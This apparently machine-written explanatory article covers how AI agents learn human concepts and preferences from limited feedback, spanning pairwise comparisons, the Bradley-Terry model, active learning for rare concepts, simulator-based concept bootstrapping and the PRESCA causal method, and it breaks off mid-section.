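# Teaching AI agents human concepts with little feedback, as a way to specify preferences

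## Concepts, preferences and pairwise comparisons

Concept teaching is a group of machine-learning methods in which a person teaches an artificial agent (a robot or a program that acts) the meaning of a word or phrase, such as "in the storage area" or "near the can", by answering questions about examples. People do this mostly to state preferences, that is, to tell the agent how to carry out a task as well as what the task is. A preference often takes only a few words to state, but an agent that works from camera images or other raw sensor data usually has no link between those words and its inputs, so human answers have to supply it. Because answering takes time, researchers judge a method largely by its feedback efficiency, meaning how little human input (counted in answers, minutes or people) it needs to reach a given result.

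Most of this research is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The usual way to teach such an agent a person's preferences is to show the person two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used these comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers have since used the technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. Researchers turned to concepts partly because they were dissatisfied with this method. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, accept that comparisons can in theory convey any preference, but call them "wildly cumbersome" for preferences that people could put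 into words.

### The ladder task

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built a small test case for this situation. In a 7 × 7 grid, a two-dimensional imitation of the game Minecraft, an agent has to drop a ladder at a target. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, craft, do nothing, or drop the ladder once it reaches the target. It can get a ladder by picking up a plank and making one at a crafting station, or by going into a storage area, picking up a broken ladder and repairing it at the same station. A human observer wants the agent to deliver the ladder without entering the storage area.

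A state is the situation at one moment, which in this setting means the positions of the agent and the objects and whatever the agent is carrying. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

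The researchers gave the agent a reward of 1 for delivering the ladder and subtracted 0.0045 for every step. They also added an artificial reward of 2 for picking up the broken ladder, so that the best policy under the original reward would go against the observer's wish. If the agent then keeps out of the storage area, that can be credited to their method. The observer was a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions in a person's place, in this case without errors.

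The observer could express the wish by writing it into the reward function, comparing pairs of behaviours, or naming the storage area as something to avoid.

### Writing the reward by hand

Suppose that each route takes 20 steps. The plank route earns 1 − 20 × 0.0045 = 0.91, and the broken-ladder route earns 2 more, or 2.91. An observer with access to the reward function might subtract 0.5 for every step inside the storage area. That is far more than the usual penalty of 0.0045 per step, but if the agent needs only three steps in there, it loses 1.5 and gains 2, so the trained agent will keep going in. Soni and colleagues subtracted 2 per step. The agent then loses 6 over three steps, which lowers the broken-ladder route's total to −3.09, so the plank route earns more.

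*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled observation study in which even experts typically wrote rewards by weighing how good each state and action was relative to others. Learning algorithms maximise cumulative reward instead, so the experts' reward functions specified the wrong task. The experts also tended to adjust a reward until it suited one learning algorithm, which is a form of overfitting.

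A more basic obstacle is that the reward function can only penalize being in the storage area if a computer can check whether the agent is there. This check takes one line of code if the program stores the agent's coordinates, but nobody can write such a line if the agent works from pictures.

### Concepts and their grounding

A concept, in this literature, is a property that a person can name and that holds, fails or holds to a degree in a given state. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) represents a concept as a function φ(s) that maps a state s to a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's robot-arm experiments, the value of "near" rises as two objects get closer and is 0 when they are more than 0.3 metres apart. The value of "in the storage area" is always 0 or 1.

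The person judges the state itself, but the agent receives only sensor data, such as a photograph or a cloud of points from a depth camera. The agent therefore needs a second function, called the concept's grounding, that computes the same number from its observations. The grounding is correct when it gives every observation the value that the person would give to the underlying state. For the ladder task, the grounding is a classifier, a trained program that takes a picture of the grid and outputs true or false. The vocabulary is the set of concepts that the person understands and the agent can already recognise.

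Once "in the storage area" is in the vocabulary, the observer only has to say that the agent should avoid it. The agent then trains on a new reward, which is the old reward minus 2 × φ(s). The observer never sees this formula.

Without a grounding, φ(s) has no value and the instruction cannot enter the reward. Soni and colleagues fed their classifiers pictures of 56 × 56 pixels in three colours, or 9,408 numbers, and no single number stands for the storage area. Whether the agent is inside it depends on the agent's position relative to a region of the picture. Object positions also differ across the ten layouts that the researchers used, so a rule about fixed pixels is unlikely to work. The observer can tell at a glance whether the agent is in the area but cannot express that in terms of pixels. The observer can, however, judge examples, and a classifier can learn the concept from enough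 positive examples (states in which it holds) and negative examples (states in which it does not). Collecting these examples is hard because a user has no obvious way to produce such states on demand. PRESCA, the system that Soni and colleagues built, finds candidates through a causal link to a concept already in the vocabulary, and it keeps each newly learned concept for later users.

Kambhampati and colleagues add that the grounding has to match how the particular user understands the word. People mostly agree on everyday words, so detectors trained on crowd workers' labels will do, but in a specialised domain the examples may have to come from the person who introduced the concept. They also expect any learned grounding to be noisy. A classifier will sometimes output "in the storage area" when the agent is not there, and anything built on it must either tolerate such errors or check with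 the user.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparing behaviours avoids the vocabulary problem. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, a person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question. A neural network, the reward model, learns a reward function that would explain the answers, and the agent trains on the reward model's output while more answers come in. The person doesn't need access to the agent's inputs or the ability to perform the task, but must be able to recognise when it is done well.

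Turning answers into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward over trajectory A and R(B) for the total over B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the totals, and equal totals give 50 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

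In the ladder task, if the reward that includes the penalty of 2 per step describes what the observer wants, the plank route totals 0.91 and the broken-ladder route −3.09. The difference is 4, so the model predicts that the observer picks the plank route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.98. Training the reward model reverses this calculation. The program starts from the observer's answers and adjusts the reward function until the predicted probabilities fit them as closely as possible.

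*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refines the formula with a scale factor β, which multiplies the difference in reward and represents how reliably the person's answers follow the reward. With β = 0.5, the 98 per cent in the example falls to 88. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the better clip is. That would lower the 98 per cent to about 93. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exponential formula with the normal distribution, which gives a curve of much the same shape.

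A more serious doubt is whether people judge a clip only by what it shows. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models choices as also reflecting the reward a person expects after the clip ends. For example, someone may prefer a clip that ends with the agent holding a finished ladder, simply because the agent is now close to delivering it. A reward function fitted with the plain Bradley-Terry model will then tend to reward holding a ladder for its own sake. People may also overlook some features of a trajectory (numerical measures of aspects of it). The model in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature a separate weight for each question, and a weight of zero means that the person paid no attention to that feature when answering.

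### One bit, and no reason

A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate reward functions, far fewer than the number of possible reward functions over images. Bıyık and colleagues measure the information a question provides as the agent's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's reward function. A question provides a full bit only if the agent considers both answers equally likely and the person has no doubt about which to give. If the agent can already predict the answer with 98 per cent confidence, the question provides at most about 0.14 bits. This is why the choice of questions gets so much attention, and why people often have to answer hundreds of them for a single task.

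The lack of a reason in a comparison is a bigger problem than how little information it carries. Suppose the observer has picked the plank route over the broken-ladder route. A reward that subtracts 2 for each of the three steps in the storage area predicts that answer with probability 0.98. A reward that ignores the storage area and subtracts 6 for picking up a broken ladder gives the same totals, and so the same probability. If the map changes so that the shortest way to the plank runs through the storage area, an agent with the first reward goes around the area when the detour is short enough, while an agent with the second walks straight through. The observer's answer doesn't favour either reward. This problem is general. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons fix only the relative order of clips and leave the reward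 for individual steps undetermined.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how badly this can go wrong. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training comparisons for each task the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. On the picking task, with images as input, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 83.3 per cent of new pairs correctly before the swap and 16.7 per cent after it. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model had evidently learned to reward the colour. The harm varied with the input and the task. With direct state measurements instead of images, picking accuracy fell from 98 to 54 per cent, while a pushing task still reached 98.7 per cent after the swap. A program generated all these comparisons, and the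 perfect overlap of size and colour is a worst case by design. Real data will rarely be so lopsided, but people seldom know which accidental correlations it contains. Attaching a short reason to each answer ("the cube is larger") recovered much of the loss.

### Explicit and tacit preferences

The preference in the cube experiment can be stated in three words, "the larger cube", so a robot that had a grounding for "larger" would not have needed a thousand comparisons to learn it. Other preferences cannot be put into words. The literature calls a preference explicit if the person can state it and tacit if they can only apply it, by recognising good and bad instances.

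The distinction goes back to the polymath Michael Polanyi, who said "we can know more than we can tell". A column in Communications of the ACM applies it to AI. People recognise faces without being able to explain how, so it makes sense for AI to learn this from examples. But the rules of Rubik's Cube are simple and known, and the column criticises researchers who had a system learn to solve the cube from billions of examples.

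*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) illustrates a tacit preference with a simulated humanoid. The benchmark's standard reward combines measurable quantities such as speed and control force, and an agent trained on it runs at the required speed but in an unnatural way. Most users could recognize a natural gait at once but could not write down what makes it natural, so comparisons suit this preference well. Staying out of the storage area, by contrast, is a preference made up of a single concept, and only the grounding of that concept is missing.

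Many preferences can be only partly put into words. A user who cannot define a natural walk can still ask a household robot to tread more softly and take smaller steps at night. Guan and colleagues argue that treating every task as tacit, and so accepting only A-or-B answers, wastes information that people could state. Kambhampati co-wrote that paper, the ladder paper and the symbols paper, so the case for explicit preferences in these works comes largely from one research group. It is compatible with the case for comparisons, because Christiano and colleagues designed their comparison method for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

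### Kinds of human answer

Someone who wants to teach a concept, or a preference built from concepts, can give several sorts of answer:

- Pairwise comparison: the person says which of two trajectories is better.
- Reason: the person adds to a comparison why the better one is better.
- Label query: the agent picks a state, and the person says whether the concept holds in it.
- Demonstration query: the person arranges a state that shows the concept, for instance by moving one object next to another in a simulator, and labels it.
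- Feature query: the person says whether some measurable aspect matters to the concept, such as the size of the objects.
- Bounding box: the person draws a box around the part of an image that shows the concept.
- Causal link: the person states that one concept must hold just before another can become true, as the agent must be in the storage area before it can have the broken ladder.
- Ordering: the person ranks clips by how strongly they show one attribute, such as softness of movement.
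- Adjustment: the person watches the agent and asks for more or less of an attribute.

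## Finding examples of a rare concept

A person can answer a label query in a second or two, so the human time needed to teach a concept depends mainly on the number of queries. The simplest approach is to ask about randomly chosen states. If the concept holds in a share p of the states, collecting N positive examples takes N/p queries on average.

If a concept holds in 8 per cent of states, collecting 100 positive examples takes 100/0.08 = 1,250 queries. If it holds in 1 per cent, collecting them takes 10,000 queries, and the person answers "no" to 9,900 of them. Bobu and colleagues timed an expert user at 100 labels in two minutes. At that pace, 1,250 queries take 25 minutes and 10,000 take three hours and twenty minutes.

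Positive examples are often this rare. When Bobu and colleagues placed pairs of household objects at random in a simulator, seven of their nine spatial concepts, including "above" and "upright", averaged 0.08 positive examples for each negative one, or about 7 per cent positive. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) studies text classifiers for rare kinds of document, which often make up 1 per cent or less of a collection. At 1 per cent, labelling 1,000 random documents yields around ten positives.

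If a concept holds in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that 100 random queries contain no positive example is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A classifier trained on only negative answers has no information about what positive examples look like.

The negative answers can also help when there are few positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares balanced training sets with sets that add many more negatives, for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative) by 0.045 on a spam dataset and 0.055 on another dataset. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The improvements are useful but small, and the classifiers trained with extra negatives caught slightly fewer positives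 on text-message spam, which they had not trained on.

### Asking where the classifier is unsure

Active learning lets the learner choose which examples a person labels. In the most common version, uncertainty sampling, a program trains a classifier on the labels so far, runs it on the unlabelled examples and asks the person to label those whose output is closest to 0.5. It adds the answers to the training set and repeats until the person wants to stop. As with Bıyık and colleagues' comparisons, an answer that the learner can already predict gives it little information. If the learner correctly gives an example a 1 per cent chance of being positive, the label provides about 0.08 bits on average.

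Asking about examples near a concept's boundary can greatly reduce the number of answers an agent needs. Suppose that "near" holds below some unknown distance between 0 and 1 metre. Asking about 50 centimetres halves the range, asking about the middle of what remains halves it again, and after ten answers the agent knows the threshold to within a millimetre. Ten random distances would leave a range of about 17 centimetres on average. The gain is smaller for real concepts, which depend on many numbers at once, but it arises for the same reason. When positives are scarce, asking near the boundary is also likely to find more of them than random sampling, because the two classes tend to be more evenly mixed there, according to *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022).

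Uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the states a classifier scores closest to 0.5, only works if the classifier's 0.5 line is near the concept's real boundary. A classifier trained on a hundred negatives and at most one positive outputs low values nearly everywhere, and the states it scores closest to 0.5 may be unrelated to the concept. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes how uncertainty sampling balances the classes under moderate skew, but under extreme skew may use up all its labels before finding a single positive.

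Uncertainty sampling can go wrong if the initial positive examples are all of one kind, even when there are plenty of them. Silcock and Löwe tested this on social media comments, 1.34 per cent of which were hate speech against a religious group. They started each classifier with 100 labelled comments, half of them hate speech, all of it targeting Muslims. After ten rounds of 100 more labels, the classifier caught 17 per cent of the hate speech against other religions with random sampling, and 2 per cent with uncertainty sampling. Their explanation is that a classifier trained on hate speech against one group confidently marks comments about the others as negative, so uncertainty sampling rarely selects them for labelling.

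Discriminative active learning did much better here. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then selects for labelling the examples that look least like those already labelled. The final classifier caught 55 per cent of the hate speech against the other religions. But with every strategy, fewer than one in five of the comments the classifier flagged were hate speech, so none of them solved the task.

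The same researchers found the opposite on news articles. The concept was "world or sports news", diluted to 1 per cent of the collection, and the initial positives were all world news. Uncertainty sampling produced a classifier that recognised 90 per cent of the sports articles, against 56 per cent for random sampling. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville, 2026) also supports uncertainty sampling. In controlled simulations on two image datasets, where the task was to sort pixels into two classes, it matched or beat random sampling even when one class was very rare.

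Most of this disagreement probably arises from differences in how well the classifier can already separate the concept from everything else, as Silcock and Löwe suggest. News topics are easy to tell apart, so a few labelled sports articles were enough, whereas their hate-speech classifiers ranked comments poorly in every round. They add that two datasets are not enough to confirm this. Someone teaching a new concept will find it hard to know in advance which case applies.

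### Favouring likely positives

A learner that lacks positive examples can ask about the states its classifier considers most likely to be positive. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) reports very good results from this rule on rare road signs. The researchers were surprised that the classifier's ranking was useful even though it gave the selected images a very low probability of showing a rare sign.

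The weakness of the rule is repetition. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, searched for photographs of a rare category, such as one bird species, and found that the most likely positives were often near-copies of each other. Uncertainty sampling had the reverse fault, since most images near the boundary were negatives. Their compromise scores an image x with classifier output f(x) as follows:

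score(x) = 1 − |0.5 − f(x)| if f(x) ≥ 0.5, and score(x) = f(x) if f(x) < 0.5

An image with output 0.55 scores 0.95, one with 0.9 scores 0.6, and one with 0.45 scores 0.45. The program therefore asks about borderline predicted positives first, then clearer ones, and asks about predicted negatives only if the batch still has room.

Each test began with one positive image and five negatives, followed by 25 rounds of ten labels each. The researchers divided every category into 32 clusters of similar images and measured the share of clusters in which a method had found at least one positive. On a skewed version of the CIFAR-100 image collection, with one of the two pretrained models they used to describe the images, their rule reached 95 per cent of clusters. Plain uncertainty sampling reached 90 per cent, and requesting labels for the images most likely to be positive reached 88 per cent. On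 plant photographs, the rule's advantage over uncertainty sampling was under one percentage point. In all the tests, the labels came from the dataset rather than from a user.

In the same experiments, discriminative active learning reached only 10 per cent of clusters on CIFAR-100, slightly fewer than random choice, which contradicts the hate-speech result. A strategy that looks for unfamiliar examples mostly finds unfamiliar negatives, because nearly everything in the collection is negative. It appears to be worth the labels it uses only when the classifier misses whole varieties of the concept.

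### Teaching on object poses first

All of these methods choose from existing examples. A robot with a simulator can also create the states it asks about. Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, a method from Bobu and colleagues, uses a simulator both to do this and to get around the size of the robot's sensor data.

A robot arm with a depth camera receives a point cloud, thousands of points on the surfaces of the objects in view. Learning "upright" directly from point clouds takes thousands of labelled examples, because the same mug gives different points from each camera position and other objects may hide part of it. The simulator that generates the point cloud also stores each object's position, orientation and bounding box size, and whether an object is upright depends on only one angle in that data. The researchers call this data privileged information, because the robot has it during training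 but not in a real kitchen.

The method depends on a simple equality. A person labels the state s, and the label is equally true of the simulator's short description of that state, o_l, and of the point cloud of the same state, o_h. If φ* is the concept as the person understands it, then

φ*(s) = φ_l(o_l) = φ_h(o_h)

where φ_l is a small classifier that reads poses and sizes and φ_h is the one that reads point clouds. The person's answers train φ_l, and φ_l then labels the training data for φ_h.

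In the first stage the person answers queries with y = 1 (the concept holds) or y = 0 (it does not). The program adjusts φ_l, a neural network with three layers of 256 units, to minimise the binary cross-entropy over all the answers:

L(φ_l) = −Σ [ y log φ_l(o_l) + (1 − y) log(1 − φ_l(o_l)) ]

If the person answered yes, a network output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes affect training the most.

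In the second stage the simulator generates 80,000 random states, and the program computes both descriptions of each. It then trains φ_h, a larger network designed for point clouds, with the same kind of loss and with φ_l(o_l) in place of the person's answer:

L(φ_h) = −Σ [ φ_l(o_l) log φ_h(o_h) + (1 − φ_l(o_l)) log(1 − φ_h(o_h)) ]

The second stage needs no human input, so random sampling there uses only computing time. With 7 per cent positive, the 80,000 states still contain several thousand positive examples. The robot keeps φ_h and no longer needs the simulator.

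### Choosing the queries

The first stage still has to find positives for φ_l. In a label query the robot builds the whole state, and Bobu and colleagues gave it three ways of doing so:

- Random: place the objects at random, which explores new parts of the state space.
- Confusion: search for the state that minimises |φ_l(s) − 0.5|, which is uncertainty sampling with states made to order. The search draws many candidate states, keeps the best and draws new ones near them.
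- Augment: take a state that the person has already labelled as the rarer kind, usually a positive, and shift it slightly.

Augment addresses rarity directly, because a small change to a cup that stands above a plate will often leave it above the plate. But it needs a first positive example to copy. If 7 per cent of examples are positive, an opening batch of 100 random queries will contain about seven. If only 1 per cent are, more than a third of such batches will contain none, and the robot has to get its first positive another way, for example from an event that can only happen if the concept holds.

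The person can also supply positive examples through demonstration queries, in which the robot chooses only which objects are involved. Half of the examples can then be positive, however rare the concept is in random states. Demonstrations take longer than labels, though. The expert user who labelled 100 states in two minutes needed ten minutes for 100 demonstrations, which is 12 seconds per positive example if half of them are positive. If the concept holds in a fraction p of random states, labelling those states takes 1.2/p seconds per positive example, which is 15 seconds at 8 per cent and two minutes at 1 per cent. By this estimate, demonstrations are faster once a concept holds in fewer than about one state in ten.

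Feature queries reduce the input to φ_l. The robot asks whether the concept concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. If the person says size is irrelevant, the program leaves out the bounding boxes. The answers to these three questions sped up learning for all nine concepts, both with label queries and with demonstrations.

### Results on nine spatial concepts

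The nine concepts describe one object on its own or in relation to a second, fixed one: "near", "upright", horizontally aligned, vertically aligned, "forward", "front", "top" and two versions of "above". A formula based on the objects' poses and sizes defines the true value of each concept. The researchers used these formulas to simulate users' answers to every query, so the labels contained no mistakes unless the researchers added some.

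For φ_l, demonstrations beat random label queries on most concepts, but not on "near" and "forward", because random placement already gives many positives for those two. Active selection helped most where positives were rarest. No strategy was best on every concept, but choosing at random between random and confusion queries, with augment mixed in, did best overall. With that mixture, φ_l reached about 80 per cent accuracy after 500 queries, which is about ten minutes of labelling at the expert's pace.

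For most concepts, the final classifier φ_h, trained on those small classifiers' labels, classified at least 80 per cent of test states correctly after 500 human answers. The same point-cloud network trained directly on the human answers reached about 70 per cent on "near" and the two versions of "above", which depend on little more than where the point clouds are. On the other six concepts it did no better than chance, even with the well-chosen queries. Those six depend on the shape and orientation of the objects, which are hard to learn from a few hundred partial point clouds.

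φ_h reached 80 per cent after 200 demonstrations, compared with 500 labels. The demonstrations take twice as long, however, at about 20 minutes compared with about ten for the labels.

The 80 per cent accuracy was measured on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative states, where guessing would score 50 per cent. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds, then among 1,000 random states with 80 positives it flags 64 of the positives and 184 of the 920 negatives, so only about a quarter of its flags are right. If only 1 per cent of states are positive, about 4 per cent of its flags are right. A robot that uses it to watch for a rare concept would therefore get many more false alarms than the accuracy suggests.

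The researchers claim less for the concepts when the robot uses them as goals. They took 1,000 states in which the concept did not hold, had a search program move one object to wherever φ_h was highest, and checked the result against the true formula. They report a success rate of over 50 per cent, compared with accuracy of at least 80 per cent on ready-made states for most concepts. Both figures are lower bounds, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some drop is to be expected, because a search for the highest output will also find states that the classifier wrongly rates highly. The method is still a clear improvement on the directly trained networks, several of which barely passed 10 per cent. These figures come from a single random seed.

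The researchers also flipped a share of the simulated answers at random. Learning still worked reasonably well with 1 to 10 per cent of labels wrong, but got much worse at 25 per cent. They caution that people may not make mistakes at random. People probably make more mistakes in borderline states, and confusion queries are chosen to be borderline, so the queries that improve φ_l most may also get the least reliable answers.

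The count of 500 answers leaves out some human work. The researchers first aligned and scaled the three-dimensional object models so that a given axis meant the same thing for every teapot, which allowed "front" to be a simple angle in the privileged information. The simulator must also store whatever the concept depends on, so poses and bounding boxes are enough for "upright" but not for "chipped" or "dirty". The researchers report that, on a real arm, the learned concepts led to good placements for objects that were not in the training data. They give no success rate, and they mention collisions between objects and the risk of failure when large parts of an object are hidden.

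### Pretrained vision models in place of the simulator

Large models trained on web images have since provided another way to shrink the input. They turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures get similar embeddings. A small classifier can learn from embeddings with few labels, much as φ_l did from poses, and it works on real photographs from the start. It needs no second stage because the robot or program can compute the same embeddings during use.

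*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) finds the first positive examples with CLIP and ALIGN, two models that place pictures and text in one shared space, so that a photograph lies near phrases that describe it. The user types a phrase such as "gourmet tuna", and the program retrieves the nearest images from a large unlabelled collection and shows the user a sample of 100 to label. The user can add negative phrases such as "canned tuna" to bring up confusing cases. Five rounds of uncertainty sampling follow, each with 100 labels.

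This study had 14 real users, volunteers who each taught a different concept. They took 2 minutes and 49 seconds on average to label 100 images, and 24 minutes to label all 600, including waiting time. After five minutes, the classifiers beat zero-shot classification, in which the program measures how close each image is to the user's phrase, by at least 3 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. After 24 minutes the lead was 16 per cent. Rarity hardly mattered by then, and adding a rule that favours likely positives brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that the first classifier may already have been good enough for uncertainty sampling to find positives and negatives in similar numbers.

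The volunteers' own labels were also more useful than other people's. On the seven harder concepts, 600 labels from the volunteer produced a better classifier than 3,000 from crowd workers who had read the volunteer's instructions. One volunteer, for example, counted only real stop signs in traffic, not drawings or posters.

Searching for a phrase is still a biased way to find first examples. Silcock and Löwe mention a search for news coverage of contraception, where articles containing "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives even though the term looks precise. A classifier that starts from a phrase search and then uses uncertainty sampling may have the same problem as the hate-speech classifiers, which never made up for what the first examples left out. Labelling a few images that look unlike anything found so far would take little effort and help guard against this.

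The amount of preparation has fallen more than the number of labels the user gives. The user no longer needs a simulator with aligned object models. *InterPreT* (2024) puts the minimum for earlier active-learning methods at 500 to 1,000 labels per concept, and Stretcu and colleagues' 600 is within that range. Zaher and colleagues stopped at 250. These counts are only a rough guide because the tasks and measures differ.

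How many human labels a pretrained model saves depends on what it has learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, let a pretrained model label the examples on which it and a smaller classifier are jointly most certain, and ask people only about the rest. They report needing less than half as many human labels as the best rival method. On a skewed collection of everyday photographs, the pretrained model alone labelled 92 per cent correctly, averaged over the categories. With people labelling a tenth of the images, the combined method reached 89 per cent and the best ordinary strategy reached 41. On medical tissue images, the pretrained model alone reached only 16 per cent, and the combined method's lead shrank to 74 against 72. A robot's view of an ordinary kitchen is probably closer to the everyday photographs. It is less clear which set the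 small game screens of the ladder task resemble more.

Robotics researchers have begun to drop the label queries too. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train classifiers for predicates, the planning literature's term for yes-or-no concepts such as "the toy is on the table". A language model proposes which of the robot's actions make each predicate true or false. These proposals are used to label the states before and after each action in recorded demonstrations, and small classifiers are trained on the labels using embeddings from DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. If a classifier cannot fit the labels, the language model receives the training error and revises its proposal. The researchers prefer trained classifiers to prompting a pretrained model at run time, because prompted classifiers tend to fail in cluttered scenes.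 Their system succeeded two to four times as often as methods that rely on prompting. It also learned three to four times faster than methods without pretrained models, measured in training time rather than human answers. The system selects predicates for their use in planning, so they need not match a concept that a person has in mind.

*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) likewise learns predicates from images with a pretrained vision-language model. It used six demonstrations for one of its tasks, cleaning up with a real robot. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) lets the user decide what the concept means and does not train a classifier. The user and the program together write a definition of the concept, including its edge cases, and a vision-language model applies the definition to each image. The user's labels are used to choose between candidate definitions.

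All of the methods that work from a collection of images can only rank pictures that exist, a limit the simulator did not have. Bobu and colleagues' robot could put a cup above a plate to ask about it. If the agent in the ladder task has never entered the storage area, no picture shows it there, and it first has to reach such a state. Soni and colleagues' system reaches such states through a concept that the agent already recognises.

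## Learning a concept from its causal link to a known one

PRESCA (preference specification through concept acquisition) finds positive examples of an unknown concept by looking for an event that can only happen if the concept holds. In the ladder task, the agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside the storage area. If the agent can already recognize "has a broken ladder", then every state just before it gets one is a positive example of "in the storage area". Soni and colleagues have the agent collect these states and show them to the user, who answers "yes" to them far more often than to random states.

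### The causal rule

Call the unknown concept T, for target, and the concept already in the vocabulary K, for known. The link T → K states that T must hold just before K can become true. Suppose the agent is in state s, takes an action and arrives in state s′. If T is the only cause of K, the rule is:

If K is false in s and true in s′, then T is true in s.

"Cause" here means a precondition. The agent must be in the storage area to get a broken ladder, but it must also face the ladder and pick it up. The rule applies only to steps in which K turns from false to true, because the agent then carries the ladder out of the storage area, where K is still true but T is false. The rule therefore implies that T is true just before the pick-up, but not whenever the agent has a broken ladder.

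Many concepts have several possible causes. The agent can make a ladder from planks or repair a broken one, so a new ladder does not show which it had. Soni and colleagues describe such cases with a structural equation, K = u(X₁, …, Xₙ), in which the Xs are the causes of K and u combines them with "and" and "or". For the ladder,

has ladder = has broken ladder ∨ has planks

where ∨ means "or". Whenever K turns from false to true between s and s′, the equation must hold with K evaluated in s′ and its causes in s. A new ladder therefore shows that the agent had planks or a broken ladder one step earlier. If the equation also mentioned the crafting station, it would read (has broken ladder ∨ has planks) ∧ at crafting station, with ∧ for "and". Every new ladder would then prove that the agent had been at the station, but would still leave the material open.

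PRESCA's equations cannot contain "not", so a user who needs a negative condition has to name it as a separate concept. Such conditions are common. In Wang and colleagues' table-cleaning task, for example, a robot may wipe a table only when no toy is left on it. Their system computes "no toy is on the table" from the simpler concept "this toy is on the table", whereas a PRESCA user would have to introduce "the table is clear".

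PRESCA asks the user to confirm a candidate state if T is only one of several alternatives, or if K's grounding is a learned classifier, which might be wrong. It skips the question only if T must have held and K is the task's goal, here "the ladder is at the target". The system can always recognise the goal, which in the worst case is the only concept in its vocabulary at the start.

### Collecting the examples

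Suppose that an earlier user has taught the agent "has a broken ladder", and a new user wants it to stay out of the storage area. PRESCA then goes through five steps:

1. The agent starts from a randomly chosen initial state and acts at random until the "has a broken ladder" classifier changes from false to true.
2. The program shows the user the state just before the change and asks whether the agent is in the storage area. If the answer is yes, the state becomes a seed example. The agent returns to a random initial state and repeats the search until it has enough seeds (40 in the first version of the system).
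3. The program picks one of the seeds, lets the agent take a few random actions from there and asks the user about the states along the way. It repeats this until it has used up its budget of questions for positive examples.
4. The agent explores at random from ordinary initial states. The program samples from the states it visits and asks about each, until the budget for negative examples runs out.
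5. The program trains a small image classifier on all the answers and adds the concept to the vocabulary.

The program stores every answer and never asks about the same state twice.

Step 3 relies on what Soni and colleagues call concept locality, the assumption that if a concept holds in a state, it probably also holds in states a few actions away. Their example is an agent that keeps holding an object until it takes the drop action. The assumption is also reasonable for the storage area, because only one of the agent's seven actions moves it to another cell. Even if every forward step led out of the area, an agent that started inside and took five random actions would still be there with a probability of at least (6/7)⁵, or 46 per cent. The assumption would fail for a momentary concept, such as "the cup is hitting the floor", because nearly all the states around a seed would be negative.

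Step 4 assumes concept rarity, meaning that the concept is false in most states, so random states are mostly negative examples. If a user teaches a common concept such as "the agent's hands are empty", random states will yield few negatives. If either assumption fails, the labels are no less accurate, because the user answers a question about every state, but the program wastes questions and ends up with too few positive or too few negative examples.

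The seeds are biased because in every one the agent is right next to a broken ladder still on the ground, and the states from the short walks are close by. The classifier therefore gets fewer examples of the far corners of the storage area, or of the area after the ladder has gone. It could partly learn "next to a broken ladder" instead of "in the storage area", much as the hate-speech classifiers in Silcock and Löwe's test learned only the kind of hate speech they started with. Longer walks would give more varied positives but leave the area more often.

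### Chains of unknown concepts

The method above needs a known concept that T directly precedes. If the agent can recognise only "has a ladder", the state just before a new ladder appears shows the agent at the crafting station. It was in the storage area some time earlier, but the rule does not say when. PRESCA therefore works backwards through the concepts in between. The user supplies the chain

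in storage area → has broken ladder → has ladder

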